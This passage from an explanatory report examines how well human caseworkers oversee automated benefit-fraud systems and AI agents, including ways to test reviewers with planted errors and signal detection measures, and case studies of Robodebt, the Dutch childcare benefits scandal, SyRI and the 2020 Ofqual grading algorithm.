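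Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so anyone relying on Article 10 should check the national law first. If a state is late, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot invent a protection against dismissal that contradicts a national statute. The directive does not apply to our benefits agency in its dealings with claimants, but a legislature could copy the directive's protection for overseers into a benefits statute almost word for word.

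### When AI agents work faster than people can read

All these time budgets assume that the software produces a flag and a caseworker checks it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that existing models of oversight were designed for systems that classify something and give a person the result. But an AI agent can carry out a series of steps by itself. In our agency, it might search payroll records, write to an employer, interpret the reply, calculate an overpayment and draft the suspension.

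If the agent takes 20 steps per claim, reviewers have 100,000 steps to check across the 5,000 flagged claims, and the 800 hours allow about 29 seconds per step. Checking only the final draft is quicker but can miss an earlier mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 900 of the 5,000 claims will contain at least one error. Some of these errors will be harmless, but if the agent misreads a letter from an employer, its draft can be internally consistent and still wrong.

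The agent's speed causes a separate problem. It might finish all 5,000 claims overnight, while the caseworkers would need 50 weeks to review them at 9.6 minutes each. A manager facing that backlog will be tempted to let suspensions take effect unless someone objects. The agency would then have stopped requiring approval before each suspension because of the backlog, without anyone deciding that claimants needed less protection.

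One solution is to limit the agent to as many suspensions as its reviewers can check. Four caseworkers with 16 hours a week between them can review 100 claims, so the agent would submit no more than 100 suspensions a week. This would sacrifice much of the agent's speed, but it could still save staff time by collecting the documents. The agency could also require approval before any step that is hard to undo. These steps include stopping a payment and writing to an employer, because the employer will still know about the fraud inquiry even if the claimant turns out to be innocent.

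A second AI could check the steps that people have no time to read. This would help most if the two systems made different mistakes. If both rely on the same model, they may misread the same letter in the same way, and the caseworker would see them agree. The agency should have people investigate a random sample of claims from the original documents, including those where both systems agreed.

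## Testing whether oversight works

Caseworkers may still confirm most of an automated system's wrong flags even if their agency gives them a good interface, enough time and protection from reprisals. The agency will find out only if somebody tests them. The tests a regulator could ask for differ greatly in cost and in what they prove.

### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests for compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. In the simplest, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI too much, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button.

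If our benefits agency passed the checklist, the auditor would know that it had issued a warning, run a course and installed a button. These measures may well help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But passing the checklist is no evidence that this agency's warning worked on its own caseworkers. The checklist also has no natural end, since an auditor could always add items about the overseer's skills or the longest permitted shift.

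In the most expensive tests, researchers watch people oversee the system for a set period. They record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the outputs they should. They can also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation. These studies give direct evidence of an effect, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not hold in another workplace, and one study is rarely enough to settle which design is best.

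The table fills in some steps between the two ends.

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Warnings, training and controls exist | Whether anyone uses them well |
| Quiz or interview | Caseworkers understand the score | Whether they apply that knowledge with a queue waiting |
| Trial on prepared files in a separate test system | Caseworkers can catch the errors in those files | Whether they do so on an ordinary day |
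| Known errors mixed into normal work | Caseworkers do catch such errors on an ordinary day | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Comparison with the software alone and people alone | Review reduces total harm | Which part of the review is responsible |

Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule could miss the agencies that most need testing, because an agency can clearly pass the checklist even if its caseworkers never read a file. It seems better to base the requirement on the stakes, so that any system that can stop someone's income needs evidence from real reviewers.

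They also worry that small businesses may give up on AI if the rules don't make clear what compliance requires. Vague standards also help careless organisations, which can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. Whoever orders a test should therefore set the pass mark before seeing the result.

### Telling skill from reluctance

A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag may have missed the error, or may have noticed something odd and decided not to act. Training might help someone who missed the error, but would do little for someone who stayed quiet out of fear of a manager. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate failing to notice a problem from choosing not to act on it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

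Suppose each file leaves the caseworker with some level of suspicion about the flag. Wrong flags arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong flags and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. A caseworker who cannot tell wrong flags from right ones has a d′ of 0. The criterion (c) is how suspicious the caseworker must be before overturning a flag, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a higher c means more reluctance to overturn.

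A hit is overturning a wrong flag, and a false alarm is overturning a right one. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of flag, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, meaning that Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

Suppose our caseworkers have a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. Their hit rate is Φ(0), or 50%, and their false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or about 16%. They overturn 500 of the 1,000 wrong flags and about 635 of the 4,000 right ones. Then a new manager starts to question every override, and their criterion rises to 1.5. They now overturn about 159 wrong flags and 91 right ones, although their ability to tell wrong flags from right ones hasn't changed.

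A tester works backwards from the two rates:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)] / 2

For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested plainer and richer displays. Its overall rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the richest, while the criterion rises from 0.31 to 0.56. On this rough calculation, the richer display mostly made people more reluctant to disagree.

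Reluctance isn't always a fault. If the aim is to minimise total harm, the best criterion is

c = ln[(right flags ÷ wrong flags) × (harm of overturning a right flag ÷ harm of confirming a wrong one)] / d′

In our agency there are four correct flags for every wrong one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.4, and the caseworkers under the new manager are close to ideal. If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as an overpayment, the best criterion is about 0.3, and the caseworkers were already too reluctant to override flags before the manager arrived. So a tester cannot call caseworkers too timid until somebody has decided how bad a wrongful suspension is relative to an overpayment.

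A tester also can't tell from the two numbers why sensitivity is low. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives three preconditions for noticing a problem, which a tester could check file by file. The information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. If caseworkers miss wages that the system counted twice, the payslip may not have been on the screen, or they may not have opened it or may have misread it. If a caseworker wrote "payslip contradicts flag" and confirmed the suspension anyway, they noticed the problem but were reluctant to override the system.

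### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies can easily calculate an override rate from their logs, which makes it a tempting measure. The table compares four teams reviewing the same 5,000 flags. As before, a wrongful suspension counts as three units of harm and an overpayment as one. With no review, the total is 3,000 units.

| Caseworkers | d′ | c | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Override rate | Harm |
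|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0.75 | 227 | 907 | 23% | 3,226 |
| Moderately skilled | 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 635 | 23% | 2,135 |
| Highly skilled | 3 | 0.1 | 919 | 219 | 23% | 462 |
| Moderately skilled, more reluctant | 1 | 1.5 | 159 | 91 | 5% | 2,614 |

Three of the teams override 23% of flags, but one of them prevents most of the harm while another causes more harm than having no reviewers would. The reluctant team overrides only 5%, which would look like rubber-stamping, yet it does better than the team that guesses.

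Override rates are more useful for detecting problems than as a target. A regulator who demanded a minimum rate would make matters worse, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting flags at random. If the agency assigns flags randomly and one caseworker overturns 5% while a colleague overturns 23%, they are applying different standards, and someone should find out which is closer to right. A sudden drop in the rate after a software update also deserves investigation, although it may only mean that the software has improved.

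### Planting wrong flags in the queue

To measure a hit rate, the tester needs flags that are definitely wrong. The agency can prepare files with known errors and mix them into the normal queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners.

The number of files depends on the precision the agency wants. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, it needs about

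n = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / E²

Estimating a hit rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 files. If caseworkers overturn 48 of them, the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. A margin of 5 points would require 384 files.

The agency also needs flags that are known to be right, because a caseworker who overturned every flag would score 100% on the wrong ones. With 96 flags of each kind, an estimated d′ of 1 (where 0 means guessing) would have a margin of error of about 0.4. That is precise enough to tell moderate skill from guessing, but not to detect a small improvement.

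Reviewing 192 test files at 9.6 minutes each takes about 31 hours a year. Preparing them takes longer. If each file takes an hour to prepare, the whole test uses about 223 hours, more than a quarter of the 800 hours the agency spends on review.

These figures describe the office as a whole. The agency should not use them to rank the four caseworkers, because each would see only 24 of the wrong flags, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The agency would also need more files to compare groups of claimants precisely. If half of the 96 wrong flags concerned claimants born abroad, the test would easily detect a gap as large as 80% of wrong flags overturned for one group and 20% for the other. But measuring the gap to within 10 percentage points could take about 190 wrong flags for each group.

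The same method can test for automation bias. The agency prepares two versions of each wrongly flagged file, one with the fraud score and one without, and gives them to different caseworkers. If caseworkers catch 70% of the errors without the score and 50% with it, the score is probably causing them to miss some. With 96 files in each version, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 14 points. This partly solves a problem Laux and Ruschemeier identified, which is that automation bias is hard to prove.

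### Realism, ethics and reviewers who know

Old claims that the agency reinstated on appeal are the easiest source of known errors. But somebody already found these errors, so they are probably easier to spot than average, and the test will overstate how well caseworkers catch errors. Invented errors are limited to what the tester can imagine. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on the 2025 seminar behind *Keeping an Eye on AI*, mentions synthetic data and sandboxes, which are separate copies of a system where mistakes harm nobody. However, a sandbox usually lacks the pressure of a backlog and an impatient manager.

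A planted file is also exposed if a careful caseworker phones the claimant and discovers that no such person exists. The agency therefore has to supply someone to answer the phone or accept that it is testing only how people read documents.

Planted errors can change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. Our software produces 1,000 wrong flags a year, so another 96 make little difference. If an improved version produced only 50, the planted ones would nearly triple the number of errors caseworkers encounter, and might keep them more alert. That could be a good reason to keep planting errors permanently, but the measured hit rate would no longer apply to an office without them.

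The test should not harm any claimant. Confirming a suspension in a planted file must not stop a real payment, and no letters about planted files must reach real employers. If the agency adapts old claims, it should remove names and other identifying details. No one should leave a mistaken flag on a real claim to see whether a caseworker finds it.

In fairness to the caseworkers, the agency should tell them that the queue contains test files, without revealing which ones, and explain what it will do with the results. Caseworkers who suspect a secret test may start overturning flags to protect themselves. Even with notice, they may try harder for a while. An agency could also cheat by clearing the backlog during test week, so an inspector should compare the time spent per file that week with the rest of the year.

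An agency learns more by running an announced trial as well as a hidden one. If caseworkers catch 80% of errors on a quiet, announced test day and 50% in a hidden trial in their normal queue, they know how to do the job, and the agency should look at their workload before paying for more training.

### Compared with what?

Caseworkers also overturn correct flags, so a 50% hit rate doesn't show that review helps. The working group on evaluation in *Challenges of Human Oversight* suggests many measures, including overseers' knowledge and mental workload, how long problems take to resolve, and whether interventions follow the protocol. An office could score well on all of these even if its protocol is bad. The group's most useful suggestion is to measure how the system performs with and without oversight.

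The agency should also measure how people perform without the software, by hiding the score for a random sample of claims and mixing in unflagged ones. It can measure how the software performs alone from the existing record of its recommendations, without letting it stop anyone's payment. The investigators who establish the right answers should not know what the caseworker decided.

Suppose the results for the 5,000 flagged claims, scaled up from the samples, look like this. The figures for people alone are invented, and harm is calculated with the same ratio as before.

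| Arrangement | Wrongful suspensions | Overpayments left running | All mistakes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| People alone | 450 | 900 | 1,350 | 2,250 |
| People with the software | 500 | 635 | 1,135 | 2,135 |

The software makes the fewest mistakes when used alone, but caseworkers using it do the least harm. An agency that chose its measure after the trial could use these results to argue for either keeping or dismissing the caseworkers.

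A sample of 500 thoroughly investigated claims would be enough to show that human review reduces harm here, by about 865 units a year compared with the software alone, give or take 440. But the sample would be far too small to detect the 115-unit difference between caseworkers with the software and caseworkers without it. The agency would not know whether the score helps caseworkers decide a claim, even if the software is useful for choosing which of 100,000 claims to open.

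### When to redesign and when to withdraw

Statistics can't supply the pass mark. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* leaves open what should happen when effective oversight is unachievable. For a system that can stop benefits, these rules seem reasonable:

- If sensitivity is low, redesign what caseworkers see and how they learn to read it.
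- If sensitivity is adequate but the criterion is far from the best one, change the targets and management practices that discourage overrides, or encourage too many.
- If review does more harm than the software alone, stop counting it as a safeguard and redesign it immediately. The software should not then run by itself, because claimants still need a hearing and the law may require a person to decide.
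- If people do less harm without the score, remove it from their screens. If wrongful suspensions still exceed the legal limit after a redesign, withdraw the software.

The rules also have to specify whether the agency or claimants should get the benefit of the doubt when a test result is uncertain. If the minimum hit rate is 50% and caseworkers catch 48 of 96 planted errors, the true rate could be 40%. Requiring the whole margin of error to lie above the minimum would raise the pass mark to 58 of 96. That is demanding, but the agency, unlike claimants, can reduce the uncertainty by testing more files.

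An agency that fails might offer to test its software more thoroughly instead. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) recounts that the EU's 2019 expert group thought intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight. More testing might well find the double-counted wages. If it cut wrong flags from 1,000 to 50, weak review would matter much less, but a promise to test should not count until the number of wrong flags has fallen.

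It is harder to decide how often to repeat the test. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, the later version of the paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum, treats this as an open problem, because software updates and staff changes can make an old result obsolete. Our agency could plant about two wrong flags a week all year, but after three months it would have only 24 results and a margin of error of 20 percentage points. It would therefore need to run a full test as soon as it installs a major update or lowers the threshold for flagging claims.

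Caseworkers should see the answer to each planted file soon after deciding it, since they otherwise seldom learn whether they were right. The supplier needs to know which errors caseworkers missed and what was on the screen. The director must see the overall result because only the director can withdraw the software, but a director who chose the software may prefer to hide a bad result. The testers should therefore send the result to the director and the regulator at the same time, and the agency should publish a summary that a claimant's lawyer can use. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a bad result could also oblige the agency to report the risk and suspend use of the software.

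### What the technical standards require

Most companies will look to technical standards to learn what counts as a pass. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, an organisation that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the organisation meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

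The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. Older guidance may give the wrong part number. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still listed human oversight under Part 1 of the framework, which now covers only logging. AESIA's guide gives non-binding practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

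The contents list that DIN published for the draft includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which goes further than the Act's wording about remaining "aware" of the bias.

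It is unclear how much further the clause goes. Its title does not specify whether a provider must test real reviewers, or what result would count as a failure. The clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room to describe an experiment in detail. No heading refers to comparing results with and without oversight, though another clause could require this.

Even a strict clause would leave a gap. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the same draft by the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Our agency's supplier could test the screen on caseworkers it recruited, but not on the agency's own staff working under the agency's backlog.

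A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), may come closer to testing whether oversight works. It went out for comment in May. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) reports that the draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and contains methods for determining whether a set of measures can manage the risks that a provider has identified. Human oversight is one such measure. But a provider might test caseworkers' ability to catch errors only when their workload is light, and the methods would not address risks that the provider had failed to identify.

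The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own draft, ISO/IEC 42105, which was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The title indicates that the draft is guidance, so an organisation could ignore its advice on testing without breaking a rule.

No finished European standard yet requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers reduce harm, and it is unclear whether either draft standard on oversight will. Once Article 14 applies, a regulator who wants such proof from a provider can argue that a system is not "effectively" overseen if reviewers miss most of its errors. A public agency can already make a test with its own caseworkers a condition of buying the software.

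## Recognising rights violations by a system that works as designed

A caseworker could pass every test that uses planted errors while the agency went on violating claimants' rights. The tester uses the agency's own rules to decide whether each planted flag is right or wrong, so the test cannot detect an unlawful rule. Somebody has to compare the rules with the law, and it helps to know what kinds of breach to look for.

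A system that works as designed can violate rights in at least five ways. It may take money from people without a legal basis. It may use a criterion that the law forbids, such as ethnic origin. It may use a criterion that looks neutral but puts one group at a much greater disadvantage without a good enough reason. It may intrude on people's private lives more than its purpose justifies. Or it may apply a rule without considering a person's circumstances, even where the law requires it to.

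| Violation | Could a reviewer with one file see it? | Would an override cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | Yes, if they know the law and can see how the system reached its result | For that person only |
| Forbidden criterion | Only if the screen lists the criteria | It can reverse the decision, but not the extra scrutiny that came before it |
| Unjustified unequal effects | No, since they appear only when someone compares groups | No |
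| Disproportionate intrusion | Partly, since the file shows one person's data but not how many other people the system searched | No, because the search has already happened |
| No room for individual circumstances | Yes, if the person gets a chance to explain them | For that person, if the reviewer may depart from the rule |

One system can commit several of these violations at once.

### Robodebt: dividing a year's income by 26

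Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who earns well in March and nothing in April can claim in April. Tax records usually give only the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income unless they proved otherwise.

Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, when they claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Under simplified rules invented for this example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Averaging gives:

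Assumed income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Benefit at that income = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

Alleged overpayment = 13 × (600 − 150) = A$5,850

With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the worker would get a demand for A$6,435. They owe nothing.

The computer's arithmetic is correct. If the worker had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it, the same formula would have produced the correct debt. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened.

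In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a class action over the scheme, Justice Murphy (2021) declared these debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of a steady income. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

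A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before the scheme, the government already compared tax and benefit records, but a mismatch was only the start of an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, making employers provide exact pay details. Robodebt's planners wanted 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and the savings they promised depended on keeping staff out of most of them. Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

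An officer who opened the shop worker's file would have seen a yearly total and 13 reports of no income. The officer could have confirmed the reports with the employer and dropped the debt. The EDPS may well be right that staff had the power to stop a wrong notice in the cases they handled, but the scheme's designers meant them to handle as few as possible. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, which called removing the human element from the scheme "a key factor in the harm it did".

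Overriding individual decisions can help an unlawful rule survive, because it satisfies the people most likely to challenge the rule. By the end of May 2017, members of Australia's administrative tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The department corrected those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. According to the Royal Commission, this was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In 2019 the department chose to recalculate one woman's debt to zero, hoping to end her court case without a ruling on the method.

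### What senior officials concealed

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme's rules and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements.

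The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) helps explain how this happened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the anti-corruption commission investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a general manager in the department that developed Robodebt, had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

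It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities and referred no one to prosecutors, because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and the 2026 report does not establish that all of them knew. The report shows that a systemic overseer can examine the rules and still miss the breach if officials mislead the overseer about the law.

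A compliance officer was unlikely to see the 2014 advice. Officers could have reported that averaged debts kept proving wrong when people produced payslips, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better channels for such feedback. It also recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This might have helped more, because even critics found it hard to believe the method was being used. Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about averaging in 2017, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

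### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was fair. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

One violation was the use of a forbidden criterion. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for closer checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator, although the tax authority did not need it for that purpose. The regulator called this discriminatory and, in 2021, fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

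The tax authority had a legitimate reason to ask some questions about nationality, since a foreign parent needed the right to live in the Netherlands to qualify for the benefit. But an official could settle that question by checking the parent's residence status. The eligibility rule gave no reason to think that a foreign parent with the right papers was more likely to commit fraud.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how applications with high scores were sent to an official who was not told why they had scored highly. The official could check the childcare contract and approve the payment, but could not see that nationality had helped raise the score. Even when the official correctly approved a payment, the parent had faced scrutiny that a Dutch parent with the same documents might have avoided. To discover the pattern, staff would have needed the model's list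 of indicators or a comparison of the parents it selected with those it did not.

The scandal also involved a rule that ignored individual circumstances. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and a parent who had paid €200 too little could have to return the whole year's benefit, which might be €10,000. An official could easily see that this was disproportionate. But the tax authority believed the law required it, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it accepted that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion. An official who made an exception in 2015 would have defied both their manager and the courts.

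In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. As in Australia, someone inside the organisation recognised the problem but had no power to stop it.

### SyRI and the harm done by searching

A system can violate rights before anyone makes a decision about a benefit. The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link records from several public bodies and find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law.

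The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI worked. Public bodies could supply 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. A processor linked the files, replaced names with codes and compared them with a risk model, which awarded points for each risk indicator. If someone's score reached a preset threshold, the processor restored their name and passed the file to government analysts, who checked for false alarms. The minister could then issue a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

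The court held that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, and it did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. Its main objection was that the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people whose records SyRI searched could verify that the intrusion was proportionate. No independent body checked in advance whether a project needed so much data.

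The court ruled against the scheme even though analysts checked for false alarms. It found this check insufficient, partly because the method for making the final selection was also secret. The ruling can be cited against an organisation that offers human review as its answer to every objection.

The claimants also argued that SyRI discriminated, since the government had used it only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the model would make biased links, for example with low income or a migration background, but it could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk because it had not seen the model. The court therefore did not find that SyRI actually discriminated. It also did not rule out risk profiles in general, or decide whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

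An analyst could remove a false alarm, and the law then required the government to destroy that person's data. But the government had already combined the person's records, as it had for everyone who scored below the threshold. Officials in the participating bodies could have done more by refusing to hand over records that a project did not need, since each body had to justify the data it supplied. But each body assessed only its own data, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

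If our agency obtained bank records for all 100,000 claims to improve its fraud score, clearing a flag would not restore anyone's privacy.

### Grades from a school's past

The 2020 exam algorithm is a simpler example of a rule that ignored individual circumstances. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, teachers ranked their pupils. For most larger classes, Ofqual then assigned grades in rank order from a set based largely on the school's past results. The best pupil at a school with no recent top grades was therefore unlikely to get one, however good their work was.

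A teacher could see what was wrong with a single pupil's result but had no power to correct it. The EDPS adds that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Teachers' predictions were generous on average, so Ofqual could not let every school override the results without abandoning standardisation. Within days of the A-level results, Ofqual abandoned it and let pupils keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

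### Equally accurate flags, unequal errors

Averaging and nationality were written into the systems' rules, so someone who read the rules could find them. But unequal effects can arise even if no rule mentions a group. Suppose our agency's score ignores ethnicity and birthplace. Group A is claimants from an ethnic minority, and Group B is all other claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
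| All claims | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Honest claims | 18,000 | 76,000 |
| Claims where the agency should stop payment | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Flags | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong flags | 400 | 600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged | 2.22% | 0.79% |

The supplier can truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, but an honest claimant in Group A is 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where groups get proportionally similar outcomes. The software could satisfy the first and still fail the second.

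The following formula shows where the gap comes from:

wrong-flag rate = detection rate × (dishonest claims ÷ honest claims) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags)

The detection rate is the share of dishonest claims that the software flags. For the two groups, this gives:

Group A: 80% × (2,000 ÷ 18,000) × (400 ÷ 1,600) = 2.22%

Group B: 60% × (4,000 ÷ 76,000) × (600 ÷ 2,400) = 0.79%

In both groups, the software flags four dishonest claims for every honest one. But the ratio of dishonest to honest claims is 2.1 times as high in Group A as in the other group, and the software detects 1.33 times as large a share of Group A's dishonest claims. An honest claim in Group A is therefore 2.8 times as likely to be flagged (2.1 × 1.33).

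The software is working as designed. When dishonest claims are more common in one group and flags are equally reliable for both groups, the software will wrongly flag honest people in that group more often unless it detects a smaller share of the group's dishonest claims. To lower the share of honest people it wrongly flags in Group A to 0.79% while keeping 80% of flags right, the software could detect only about 28% of that group's dishonest claims, compared with 60% in Group B.

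The agency can reduce the difference in detection. If the software detected 60% of dishonest claims in both groups, Group A would have 300 wrong flags instead of 400, and the ratio would fall to 2.1, but the agency would miss 400 more dishonest claims. It would also have to change what the score measures, since a separate threshold for an ethnic minority would itself use ethnicity.

The agency must also have an accurate estimate of how common dishonest claims are. The true rates in the table are 10% and 5%. If the agency counted only the cases its software found, it would see 8% and 3%, and would overestimate the relative difference between the groups. The claimants in the SyRI case similarly argued that searching only poor districts turns up more irregularities there, which seems to confirm the districts' reputation. Checking a random sample of claims from both groups would avoid this bias.

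Careful caseworkers would not close the gap. If they caught half the wrong flags in each group, 200 would remain in Group A and 300 in Group B, and Group A's rate of wrong flags would still be 2.8 times Group B's. To equalise the rates while overturning 300 of Group B's 600 wrong flags, they would have to overturn 329 of Group A's 400, which they could do only by looking harder for mistakes in one ethnic group's files than in the other's.

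### When the gap is indirect discrimination

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers social security. Under it, an apparently neutral criterion or practice is indirect discrimination, regardless of intent, if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation using it cannot justify it objectively. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their ethnic origin, and the directive allows almost no justification for it.

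Claimants in Group A would argue that honest claimants in their group are wrongly flagged about 2.8 times as often as those in Group B. The agency would reply that 97.8% of honest claimants in Group A and 99.2% in Group B are never wrongly flagged, which makes the groups sound almost equal. The claimants have the better argument, because they object to how the agency distributes a serious harm, and the high share of people spared does not address that objection. With this many claims, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But EU law sets no fixed ratio, so a court could disagree.

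The agency would then have to justify the practice. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim, and a score that is right four times out of five is probably a suitable way to pursue it. The agency must also show that the practice is necessary, which is harder. Suppose the score adds points for irregular wages, which are more common in Group A. If checking payslips before flagging would remove most of the resulting errors for a few hundred staff hours a year, the agency would struggle to explain why it had not introduced the check. If it had tried the workable alternatives and a gap remained, a court might accept the gap. The higher rate of dishonest claims in Group A helps to explain the gap, but the agency must still look for a less harmful method.

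Whether a criterion is forbidden also depends on which characteristics the law protects. Our earlier example of extra points for birth abroad might not count as ethnic discrimination under EU law, although it looks like an obviously forbidden criterion. In the Jyske Finans case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lender had not discriminated on grounds of ethnic origin when it asked a customer born outside the EU for extra identification, reasoning that country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin. Claimants born abroad might do better under the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans discrimination on more grounds, though it also lets a government try to justify the difference in treatment.

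### Is it just a badly written specification?

A software engineer might say that a "violation by design" is just a specification error. On this view, Robodebt's planners had to turn a law about fortnightly income into a formula and mistakenly chose one about yearly income. The engineer would conclude that they needed only a better list of requirements.

The engineer would be right about some cases. Suppose our agency's specification requires the software to count a refunded work expense as income, because whoever wrote the rule misunderstood the benefits law. The director would presumably correct the rule once someone explained the mistake. Until then, the software would still violate rights by design, because it would be following its specification.

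Robodebt had both a malfunction and a fault in its design. Its online system sometimes failed to match employers' names and so counted the same earnings twice. The specification didn't call for this, and a technician could repair it. Income averaging was part of the specification and would have continued after the repair. A specification error becomes a policy when the people responsible learn of the breach and keep the rule. Averaging might have begun as an honest misreading of the law, but after the legal warning in 2014 the department could no longer call it an oversight.

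Other violations would occur even if the specification were flawless. SyRI's secrecy was deliberate, and the government argued that people who knew the indicators might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In the two-group example, most of the gap remains even if the programmer does exactly what the agency wants. Better requirements cannot solve these problems unless the agency is willing to give up something it wants, such as secrecy or some of the money it recovers.

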